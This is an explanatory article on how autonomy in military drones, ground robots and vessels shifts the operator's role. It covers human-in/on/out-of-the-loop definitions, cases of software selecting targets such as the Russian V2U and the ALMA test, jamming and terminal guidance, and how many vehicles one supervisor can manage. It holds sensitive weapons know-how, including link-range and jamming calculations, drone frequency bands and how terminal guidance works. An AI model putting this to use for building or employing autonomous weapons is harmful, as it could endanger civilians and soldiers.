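# How autonomy in unmanned military aircraft, land vehicles and vessels changes the operator's role, and the security risks that follow

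## What do unmanned military vehicles decide for themselves?

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, land vehicle, surface vessel or submarine craft with no person aboard. Armed forces use them to watch an opponent, carry supplies, search for mines and attack. The aircraft are usually called drones, and some official documents use "uncrewed" instead of "unmanned". For most of their history, a person steered these machines by radio or wire. Onboard software now does a growing part of that work, largely because an opponent can jam a radio link. The person's job shifts from driving one machine to setting goals, monitoring and stepping in when something goes wrong, which engineers call supervisory control.

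Saying that software decides something means only that no person has decided it, either in advance or at the time. It does not imply that the software understands the decision.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, a person makes every steering decision from a distance. Automation handles a fixed routine, such as holding an aircraft's altitude or flying it home along a stored route after it loses contact. Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose its own actions toward a set goal in conditions that nobody scripted. A vehicle that drives through a list of coordinates is automated, but if it can also work out its own way around a fallen tree, it is autonomous, at least in its navigation.

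The boundary between automation and autonomy is not sharp. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a study by an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, uses "autonomy" to cover both actions a system performs automatically and those in which it governs itself within programmed limits. A machine that runs without an operator is not necessarily choosing anything. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) classes guided bombs as "scripted" systems, which follow a plan that people wrote beforehand, with no human intervention after release.

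A useful answer therefore has to name a function: navigation, recognising objects, coordinating with other vehicles, choosing a target or attacking. Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia, shows that a vehicle can be autonomous in some of these functions and not in others. Operators picked the final targets on their screens. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, each quadcopter could correct its course after losing the pilot's signal and use computer vision to identify and rank possible targets.

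Software can also take over coordination alone. Some Ukrainian units fly small groups of drones with software from Swarmer, a US start-up, and the drones decide among themselves which attacks first and when, according to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*. A person still decides whether to use lethal force. "You set the target and they do the rest," said an officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times.

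### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists describe human control over the decision to attack in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a weapon finds, selects and strikes a target. With a human in the loop, the machine attacks only after a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, it can attack by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself, and no one authorises the attack, watches or can stop it.

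Under the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The definition also covers "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can interrupt. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security matches semi-autonomous weapons roughly to a human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons to a human on the loop.

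A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous even if nobody can recall it, as long as the crew follows procedures that make the seeker likely to find only the targets the operator chose.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on what it means for a person to have selected a target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a type, such as every tank of one model, does not. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, the directive does not make clear whether they are still attacking what the commander selected. The same drones could therefore count as semi-autonomous at launch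 and arguably as autonomous a few minutes later.

Official usage is also changing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision uses "human in the loop" only for systems "in which a human initiates actions". It also describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is close to a human on the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

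### The ten-step scale, and why the Pentagon's advisers dropped it

Engineers long tried to answer the question with a number. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the best-known scale in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea craft. In the form that later writers usually give, its steps are:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
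2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
10. It settles everything and acts without regard to the person.

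In an attack, a human is in the loop at step 5 and on the loop at step 6. From step 7 upward, the human learns of the attack only afterwards, if at all.

Other scales followed. The team behind the X-45, an experimental US unmanned combat aircraft, used four levels, and the US Army wrote ten for its Future Combat Systems programme. The National Research Council found it hard to match the steps of one scale to those of another, and the X-45 scale suggests why. At its lowest level, "manual operation", a person directs all mission functions, but the vehicle "still flies autonomously". The level reflects who directs the mission but not how autonomously the vehicle flies. The council concluded that no single number could describe a vehicle completely, so it tried using two dimensions: how many different activities a mission contains and how autonomously the vehicle performs each one.

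Seven years later the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to abandon levels altogether. It argued that a system can sit at more than one level at once, because it runs several functions at the same time and only some of them need a person. The scales also suggest that a designer can fix one level for a class of vehicle and keep it for the whole mission, when in practice the division of labour changes between launch, search and attack. The board's broader complaint was that levels had led designers to focus on the computer at the expense of how the computer and its operator work together.

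It recommended that designers replace levels of autonomy with a written account of which functions the person performs and which the computer performs, for each phase of a mission and for each rank from vehicle operator to mission commander. It also recommended that they state the trade-offs. For instance, software tuned to expected situations gives more precise results in those situations but fails more easily in others.

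The three loop positions are also a short scale, so the board's objection applies to them when someone uses them to describe a whole vehicle. They work for describing a single function, the attack.

### Air, land and sea

An aircraft meets few obstacles, and satellite navigation gives its position for as long as the signal holds. But most fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and wait for instructions, and if the link breaks in the last seconds of an attack, the operator cannot make corrections. Many small attack drones therefore carry terminal guidance, software that steers the last part of an attack after a person has picked the target. The American Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, an aircraft that circles over an area and then dives into a target. According to Just Security, people largely piloted its earlier versions and gave up control only at the final dive. The software decided how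 to reach the target a person had selected, and could keep pursuing it if the link failed. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons-technology specialist at the University of Notre Dame, reports in Salon that a Ukrainian module provides similar guidance over the last 500 metres.

Unlike most aircraft, a land vehicle can stop. But it has to get past ditches, walls and undergrowth, and hills and trees block its radio. Just to travel, it needs the kind of perception that an aircraft may need only near its target. In one US programme that the National Research Council describes, a vehicle used laser ranging and stereo cameras to build a three-dimensional map of its immediate surroundings, and its software plotted short paths through the map toward a goal.

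The Estonian THeMIS, a tracked carrier already in the field, finds its way between points that a person has set when it is in its autonomous modes. Ukraine has received it for moving casualties and clearing routes. Defence Industry Europe's *Milrem Robotics integrates Saab’s Sirius Compact sensor with THeMIS UGV* reports that it carried a Swedish sensor at an Arctic exercise in 2025. Armed groups of such vehicles are still at the trial stage. *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway*, from the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, describes a ten-day trial in snow with degraded links, in which some vehicles drove autonomously and others by remote control. The organisers demonstrated parts of a scenario in which one team, in an armoured vehicle several kilometres back, controlled all the vehicles.

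A surface vessel can stay at sea for weeks with nobody aboard to notice a failing pump or an approaching fishing boat, so its software has to manage the vessel's condition and deal with the traffic around it. Radio hardly travels under water, and sound carries little data. A submerged craft also gets no satellite position, so it works out where it is from motion sensors and instruments that measure its speed.

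That isolation led undersea craft to become more autonomous early. In 2005 the National Research Council found that unmanned systems able to detect, classify and identify targets by themselves existed mainly under water. Its examples include REMUS, a torpedo-shaped craft that navies use to search for mines. REMUS follows its search pattern and maps what it finds, and people decide what to do about the mines. In an April 2003 experiment, an undersea craft detected and mapped threats on the surface and sent their type and position to a submarine. The submarine replied with instructions on which targets to search out and verify.

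### Four cases in which software chose

Software that selects its own targets predates the current wave of AI. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, searches for radar signals and dives at the transmitter. People decide when and where to launch it, and that it will attack radars. The software selects which radar to attack, and according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, nobody needs to know the radar's location at launch. Little of this is disputed, because Harpy is advertised as a weapon for hunting radars. Just Security says it arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Harpy needs only fairly simple recognition because few other objects emit a signal like a radar's, whereas telling a tank from a tractor in a camera image is much harder.

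Ukrainian military intelligence found a Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer from the US chipmaker Nvidia, on board Russia's V2U drone, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain. According to McAuliffe in Salon, its software can also recognise and track objects and select potential targets. People choose where to send the drone and what to load into its memory.

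The V2U variants that Ukrainians recovered in late 2025 no longer had external communications equipment, so it is unlikely that anyone could steer or stop them after launch. If those variants selected targets, they did so with the human out of the loop. But the hardware shows only what a V2U could do, not what it selected on a given flight. The examiners also belong to one side of the war, and Just Security says only that a V2U "reportedly" completes a whole attack alone. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2012 that people supervise all autonomous systems at some level. For a drone with no receiver, that is true only if programming it before launch counts as supervision.

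On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived toward a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a building beside it and killed three people. The New York Times reported in August that software had guided the drone at the end of the attack, and other outlets relayed the report, including The Insider in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). According to Ukrainian officers and investigators, operators had sent the drone to that station, and the software then picked the exact point to hit, probably the propane tanks.

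Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* describes two drones that reporters saw after they had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Both had a Jetson Orin inside. Ukrainian specialists found no antennas for remote control, but this alone is weak evidence that the drones chose their own targets, since a drone without a link may simply be flying a programmed route. The software is stronger evidence, because investigators opened an unencrypted module and concluded from its code that developers had trained the system to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, also reports the unencrypted module.

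Still, Ukrainians did the forensic work, and Nvidia confirmed only that the computer in a photograph was its product. The drone struck a wall, so the claim that it was heading for the tanks is an inference. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said that if the findings hold, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

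Accounts also disagree about how autonomous the drone was. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes it as "guided entirely" by AI. McAuliffe calls its targeting less comprehensive than the V2U's, and Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* reports Bondar as saying that such technology does not amount to full autonomy at every stage of an operation. Most of the disagreement disappears when the functions are considered separately, since people chose the place and software chose the object there. Whether the weapon was autonomous still depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, then in American terms an operator selected it and the software only supplied terminal guidance. If the target was a propane tank, the software picked it out as a member of a class, and the weapon was autonomous.

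The Swedish test of January 2026 took place under far more controlled conditions. It was part of ALMA, a programme by the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors for a cheap loitering munition that uses AI from the Uppsala company Scaleout Systems. The drone found several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320. People set the parameters and pressed the start button, and a standby pilot never took over.

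It is less clear how much choice those parameters left the machine. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* refers to onboard logic that selects targets according to "mission requirements", while Tom's Hardware describes parameters "to engage an armored engineering vehicle". Taken literally, the second wording means that people had already chosen the type of target and the machine only had to find a vehicle of that type.

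Most of the evidence here comes from the developer's own video and posts. TechRadar points out that BAE's release about the event does not mention the strike, and that the drone stayed connected throughout. Because a pilot could intervene, the test had a human on the loop. It showed that the drone did not need the link, but not how it would behave under jamming. Scaleout also ran a test at Karlskoga in −18 °C, which Tom's Hardware treats as separate. That test ran a small object-detection model on the same family of Nvidia computer that Ukrainians found in the Russian drones. The company claims 30 frames per second at a speed of about 20 metres per second, or one frame for every two-thirds of a metre flown. Neither test was combat use, and no purchase of ALMA has followed so far.

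### Able to attack alone, yet semi-autonomous

The organisers in Sweden chose to keep a pilot ready, although the software did not need one. Armed forces make similar choices with weapons in service. The Altius 600 and 700, from the US company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, and Anduril has marketed them with an "operator on the loop". But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator has to decide whether to engage, which puts a human in the loop. The drone could arguably qualify as an autonomous weapon, but its design and operating procedure make it semi-autonomous in use.

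The US Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, so the class depends on intention as well as engineering. A weapon with an autonomous mode counts as autonomous only if the force intends to use that mode, and most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials.

Outside observers have difficulty telling whether an unmanned vehicle acted autonomously, because a setting or an order leaves little trace in wreckage. A United Nations report of 2021 described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters with no data link between operator and munition, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes that and says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. The aircraft's capabilities do not settle the dispute, since the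 same aircraft might operate with or without human control. Where the hardware already allows both, an armed force may need only a new order to switch from one to the other.

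## Why are armed forces giving them more to decide?

The main reason is that the radio link can fail. A remotely driven vehicle has to send its operator a camera picture and receive commands without a break, or it cannot move, see or fire. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that most unmanned systems fall out of the sky or drift off course once jamming, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth cuts the link. A vehicle with software that can carry on alone is less affected by the loss. Armed forces also hope autonomy will keep drone operators alive, make up for a shortage of soldiers and let them field more vehicles than they have people to drive, although remote control or a cable can do part of this too.

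### How a vehicle loses its link

The radio frequencies that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so nothing can block the path between the operator's antenna and the vehicle. Over smooth ground, the maximum distance in kilometres is about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. An operator with a ten-metre mast can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from about 54 kilometres away. When the drone drops to two metres to hit a vehicle, the limit falls to about 19 kilometres. That lower limit always applies to a small surface vessel with its antenna two metres above the water, and hills, trees and walls can also block the signal to a land vehicle. A relay aircraft or a satellite extends the range, but it gives the opponent another link to attack.

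A jammer transmits strong radio energy on the frequencies the link uses, so the receiver can't pick out the operator's signal. Russia uses large jammers with their own generators to disrupt wide areas, and portable ones to protect a valuable target within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and US manufacturers for the paper.

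The portable jammers take effect in the last seconds of an attack because radio power falls with the square of distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 200 metres from it, the jammer is 50 times closer, and at equal transmitting power its signal arrives 2,500 times stronger. A link that has held for the whole flight can therefore fail just before impact, when trees and buildings also start to block the signal as the drone descends. If the link fails 300 metres from the target, a drone flying at 20 metres per second still has 15 seconds to fly, during which the operator cannot correct for wind or a moving target.

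Operators respond to jamming by changing frequencies. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study by Oleksandra Molloy, draws on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. It reports that in 2023 Ukraine's small attack drones worked mainly in two bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. They now use frequencies from 300–400 up to 1,200 megahertz, and newer digital links hop between frequencies. The jammers along the front cannot cover that whole range, but neither side can count on a clear channel, and Ukrainian jammers frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones.

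### Steering the last stretch without a pilot

Terminal guidance is the most common answer that involves autonomy. It usually runs on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which are small, cheap aircraft whose pilots watch the camera feed through goggles. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a camera and computer board for these drones at about $50 to $100.

The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target in the video and flips a switch. A red square appears around the target, and the onboard computer takes over the flying. One algorithm finds the target again in each new video frame, while another steers the drone toward it. A neural network updates the target's outline as the target turns or grows in the picture. If the link to the pilot then drops, the drone keeps steering toward the target because the camera, computer and motors are all on board.

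This works only if the pilot can mark the target from outside the jammer's range. According to CSIS, the distance at which such software recognises a target has grown from 300 metres, the edge of a portable jammer's range, to about a kilometre in combat.

If jamming begins before the pilot has marked a target, VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, has a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed zone. Some early "automated" attacks may have involved little more than this, in which case the drone would have missed a target that drove away. The War Zone's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine's* found the claims made for two early videos "a bit overblown", since they showed an autopilot keeping the drone on course after the link had weakened or broken.

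*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, Reuters, 29 November 2025) describes a strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. The pilot, call sign Mex, said that without the AI guidance "we simply could not hit it". He said the software was trained on objects such as cars and motorcycles, and that when he places the marker two or three kilometres out, it adjusts itself to the vehicle.

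The strike is often cited as an example of a drone finishing an attack after losing contact, and Amy McAuliffe writes in Salon that the link was disrupted. Pavlov and Hunder say only that drones of this kind can fly on after losing contact, not that this one did. At 20 kilometres, though, a drone close to the ground is about at the radio horizon, where the link can fail even without jamming. The target is also uncertain, though it was probably a tank. The software followed the object that Mex had marked, and would have done the same if Mex had marked the wrong one.

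### From one hit in seven to three in four?

The best-known figures for terminal guidance come from Bondar's 2025 study, in which around 10 to 20% of attacks hit under manual control and around 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation. Breaking Defense (2025) and others repeated them. Bondar writes that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed the figures were correct, but they do not come from a test, and her interviewees included makers of autonomous navigation software. She also reports a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits only the low end of her ranges. An increase from 20% to 70% is a factor of 3.5, but one from 15% to 75% is a factor of five.

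If every drone has the same chance p of hitting, a hit takes 1/p drones on average, which is about seven at 15% and 1.3 at 75%. To be at least 90% sure of a hit, a unit needs 15 drones at 15% and two at 75%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. But a jammer that stopped the first drone will probably stop the second, so manual attacks on a protected target may go worse than these averages.

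Estimates of the success rate without AI vary widely. Operators told Bondar that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024 and early 2025, kept his own count and reported in War on the Rocks that 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target. In GZERO Media's *Ukraine aims to produce game-changing drones*, Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian technology accelerator, estimated 30 to 50% for existing drones and said AI might achieve 80%. A rate of 75% would be less than double Jajcay's 43%. The success rate also changes with jamming, and Makarchuk says the share of drones reaching their targets keeps falling, according to Euromaidan Press.

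More recent evidence consists of strike counts. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, cites 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 by intermediate-range drones, which use AI to home in on targets. The hit rate can't be calculated without the number of drones launched.

Even so, the software is cheap enough to pay for itself without performing as well as the interviewees claimed. One-way attack drones cost as little as $400, so at a 15% hit rate, each hit costs about $2,670 in drones. A $100 guidance module raises the price per drone to $500 and pays for itself once the hit rate reaches 19%. For a team that already hits 43% of the time, the rate would have to reach 54%. Some drones also need a digital camera, which raises both thresholds.

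### Too few operators, and too many of them dying

Drone crews have become targets. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade, facing the Russian drone unit Rubicon, lost up to 70% of its drone operators in one week. This was the brigade's worst week and not a normal rate of loss. Replacements are scarce, however. Mykhailo Fedorov said on becoming defence minister that 200,000 troops were absent without leave, and frontline units operate at 50 to 60% of their authorised strength. Fedorov has said that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield".

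The near-term plan is to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as the ultimate aim. Distance already protects operators. In late 2025, armed ground robots held Ukrainian frontline positions for 45 days, with reloads every 48 hours, while their operators stayed in safe locations. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using dozens of remotely operated land vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. But operators who move farther back depend on a longer link. Reducing operator losses is therefore a reason for autonomy mostly because jamming and the horizon can cut that link.

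The shortage of soldiers is a more direct argument for autonomy, because remote control takes a lot of people. Bondar and Mande count three to six for a single FPV strike: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and jamming displays, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the attack. Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy. Its dependence on them has grown since. Thomas (2026) cites Fedorov's figure that drones account for over 95% of strikes, while Bondar and Mande put the share at roughly 80%. Fedorov, who has since left the ministry, now wants an "Army of Robots".

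Terminal guidance eases the shortage somewhat because it reduces the number of attempts per hit, and soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day. But a pilot still has to find and mark each target. To run more vehicles than it has pilots, a force must also hand over navigation and coordination to software. Serhiy Kupriienko, chief executive of the swarm-software company Swarmer, told Reuters, in a report carried by Kyiv Post, that human pilots struggle with operations involving more than five drones and that 10 or 20 are "virtually impossible". His figures need independent support because his company sells software for this purpose.

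Speed is another motive in air defence. Ukraine designed its Octopus interceptor to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that when many drones arrive at once, waiting for approvals can lead to more deaths than letting the machine fire under rules that people set beforehand.

### The American programmes

US officials emphasize cost and numbers more. After the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran in April 2026, it used 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to recover the crew of two. Bondar and Mande cite this as an example of the resources that putting people at risk can require. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September 2026 and said the military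 needs "both quality and quantity".

The command does not exist yet. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that Hegseth's memorandum orders officials to plan how to establish it by 1 October 2027. The president can establish the command and then notify Congress, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may need new legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has drafted its own version, a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with more limited purchasing powers.

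The money has also only been requested. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* puts the fiscal 2027 request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's existing office for this work, at about $54 billion, roughly 240 times the $226 million or so it had received before. The request for all drone and counter-drone items together is nearly $74 billion. Congress had not settled its overall spending totals for the year when Defense Daily reported on them before a shutdown deadline.

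Bondar and Mande consider buying drones easier than coordinating them, because each US service is building separate software to do so. The Army also plans to field autonomous combat vehicles, breaching systems and resupply craft on land and water by fiscal 2028. That is ambitious, because Bondar found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had not yet tackled autonomous navigation for ground vehicles in practice.

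### What the drones still cannot do, and what a cable can

At a webinar in late 2026, Bondar said that the technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention has not yet lived up to its promise, according to Defense Daily. Earlier that year, she and Mande wrote that no one has fielded a drone that is fully autonomous from start to finish and that Russia's V2U comes closest, although later in the same paper they describe Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Fedorov said in July that Ukraine had used a drone in occupied Crimea that chooses its own targets without a radio connection, but that the drone was not in mass production.

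The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports that the computer a cheap drone can carry partly limits greater autonomy. The consequences of an error are another obstacle. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a system error could make a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own a danger to friendly troops or civilians. He expects operators to remain necessary in the medium term, at least to guide the drone to the right area.

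Estimates of how many drones have such functions differ. In 2024, Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, equal to about 0.5% of that output. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, July 2026) describes terminal guidance as widespread, on short-range quadcopters since 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones since 2026. McAuliffe, writing in September, still called drones with autonomous functions a small percentage of the millions deployed and noted that no reliable estimates exist. The two accounts are compatible, because even 1% of the 4.5 million FPV drones that Ukraine made in 2025 would be 45,000 aircraft.

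Russia and Ukraine have also found a way to defeat jamming while keeping a human pilot. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable behind it that carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and the link doesn't need a line of sight. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) found that both countries had run into difficulties with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and had turned to making large numbers of fibre-optic ones. Russia's Lancet-3 reportedly had faults in its automatic lock-on. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, September 2026) reported that fibre-optic models had risen from about 20% to 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses.

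One branch of the Ukrainian forces has thus strongly favoured the cable, which weakens the claim that jamming leaves them no choice but autonomy. But the cable's spool adds weight, the glass can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range, which rules it out for raids hundreds of kilometres into Russia. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* suggests that terminal guidance may also be cheaper. A fibre-optic drone also needs a pilot from launch to impact, so it doesn't help an army that has more drones than pilots.

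## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

An army with more drones than pilots has to assign several vehicles to each person. Estimates of how many one person can supervise vary widely. Serhiy Kupriienko of Swarmer said that pilots struggle with more than five. People in simulator studies have reached their limits at three to about ten, while one person in an American field trial commanded about 100. The numbers differ largely because the people were doing different work.

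### Neglect time and interaction time

Under supervisory control, a person can give one vehicle a goal, such as a stretch of road to search, and then attend to another until the first gets stuck, finds something or finishes. Engineers call the number of vehicles one person can supervise effectively the fan-out.

A simple estimate needs only two quantities. The neglect time, NT, is how long a vehicle runs acceptably without attention. The interaction time, IT, is how long each intervention takes. One cycle of running alone and getting help therefore lasts NT + IT. With N vehicles, the person spends N × IT on interventions in each cycle and has no time to spare once N × IT = NT + IT. Dividing both sides by IT gives

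N = NT/IT + 1.

If a vehicle can run for 60 seconds without help and each intervention takes 10 seconds, one person can serve 60/10 + 1 = 7 vehicles. The 1 is the vehicle the person is helping while the other six run alone.

Before helping, the operator may have to notice an alert, find the vehicle on the map and work out what has happened. If this keeps the vehicle waiting for a time WT, each intervention takes IT + WT, and the estimate becomes NT/(IT + WT) + 1. Ten seconds of waiting reduces the estimate from seven vehicles to 60/20 + 1 = 4. To get back to seven, the engineers would have to double the neglect time to two minutes or build a display that makes the problem obvious at once.

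### What the formula leaves out

One person can handle seven vehicles without delay only if they need help one at a time, but in practice several alarms can come at once. If the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distributions common in queueing theory, the person will already be busy almost three times in four when a vehicle needs help, and the average wait will be about 16 seconds. With four vehicles the average wait falls to about five seconds, but the person then has nothing to do for almost half the time. The wait matters most for a fixed-wing aircraft, which at 30 metres per second covers nearly half a kilometre in 16 seconds.

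Switching attention also takes time, because the person has to recall what each vehicle was doing and why. With more vehicles there is more to recall, so WT rises with N, although the formula requires it to be constant. This may help explain why some simulator studies found such low limits. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier work and reports that people tracked targets better with two vehicles but found three or more hard to manage. In a simulated reconnaissance mission with four vehicles, the operator's workload was above the acceptable limit most of the time, even though the setting was benign. The mission suffered most when the operator also had to communicate.

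The formula treats the vehicles as identical and independent, but one vehicle can increase the attention another needs. Andersson and Othman (2026), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, showed 33 people video simulations of a land vehicle carrying supplies while a drone scouted the route ahead. When the drone's information conflicted with the land vehicle's sensors, people were more likely to take over manually, although they did not take significantly longer to decide. Such conflicts can arise because the road changed between the drone's visit and the land vehicle's arrival. Adding a scout can therefore shorten the land vehicle's neglect time.

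The formula also works only if the supervisor can contact a vehicle when it needs help. A submerged craft may have no usable link for hours, so its supervisor can only give it instructions before it dives and at planned contacts.

The largest omission is the extra time a person needs to judge targets rather than just keep vehicles moving. Redirecting a drone around an obstacle may take ten seconds, but deciding whether a truck on its camera feed is military may take much longer. If each drone finds a possible target after a minute and the person needs 30 seconds to compare the image with other information, the estimate falls to 60/30 + 1 = 3. A force that counts only navigation interventions will overestimate how many armed vehicles one person can supervise.

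### One commander and about 100 robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tested supervision outside the laboratory in two programmes. In one, CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), one commander directed several cooperating aircraft. When the tests cut communications and satellite navigation, the aircraft carried on with the commander's plan. This is useful against jamming, but it provides little evidence about how many aircraft one person can supervise, because nobody can supervise an aircraft while the link is down. The limit then depends on how well the aircraft can carry out the plan alone.

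In the OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), one person directed a mixed swarm of land vehicles and aircraft through a mock town. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, conclude that one person can. They studied the commanders of one team at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. On the main test days the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles, all small commercial models, and 30 to 125 simulated ones, though not always at the same time.

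The commander stood in a separate room, out of sight of the vehicles, and saw a three-dimensional model of the town through a virtual-reality headset. The team had prepared a mission plan, and the commander launched its phases and added orders as information came in. Each order was a "tactic", such as surveying the outside of a building. The commander could choose the vehicles or let the software pick suitable ones nearby, and each vehicle then planned its own route. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams compares this to selecting a play and making minor adjustments to it.

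To measure workload, the researchers recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and voice. An algorithm turned the readings into a score every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 showed overload (3.1%, though the paper prints 3.2%). The overload scores were clustered, and eight of the twelve measured shifts included some. On 16 November, when official visitors were watching and the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, about 16% of the scores in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The share dropped below 5% after the visitors left.

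The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. The radio network had been failing, and the commander was trying to issue orders while the team restarted the control system with 30 simulated vehicles. These problems caused the overload, not the number of vehicles on the move. One commander later described feeling "red lined" when he could not trust the software to allocate vehicles and had to pick them himself. At one point he had to select only the simulated aircraft from a mixed group, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. At another, the displayed positions were at least half a minute old. A failure of the shared network or software shortens every vehicle's neglect time at once, while each intervention also takes longer.

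The 3.1% figure is uncertain. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. That estimate may be too low for someone watching dozens of vehicles. Stress, however, seems to have raised the estimates of physical effort. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on it since 2017, so a newly trained soldier might do worse.

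On 16 November the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but that total included simulated vehicles and covered a two-hour shift. Other people changed the aircraft batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes, watched for safety and ran the computer that passed orders to the vehicles. So although there was one commander for about 100 vehicles, the ratio of people to vehicles was much higher.

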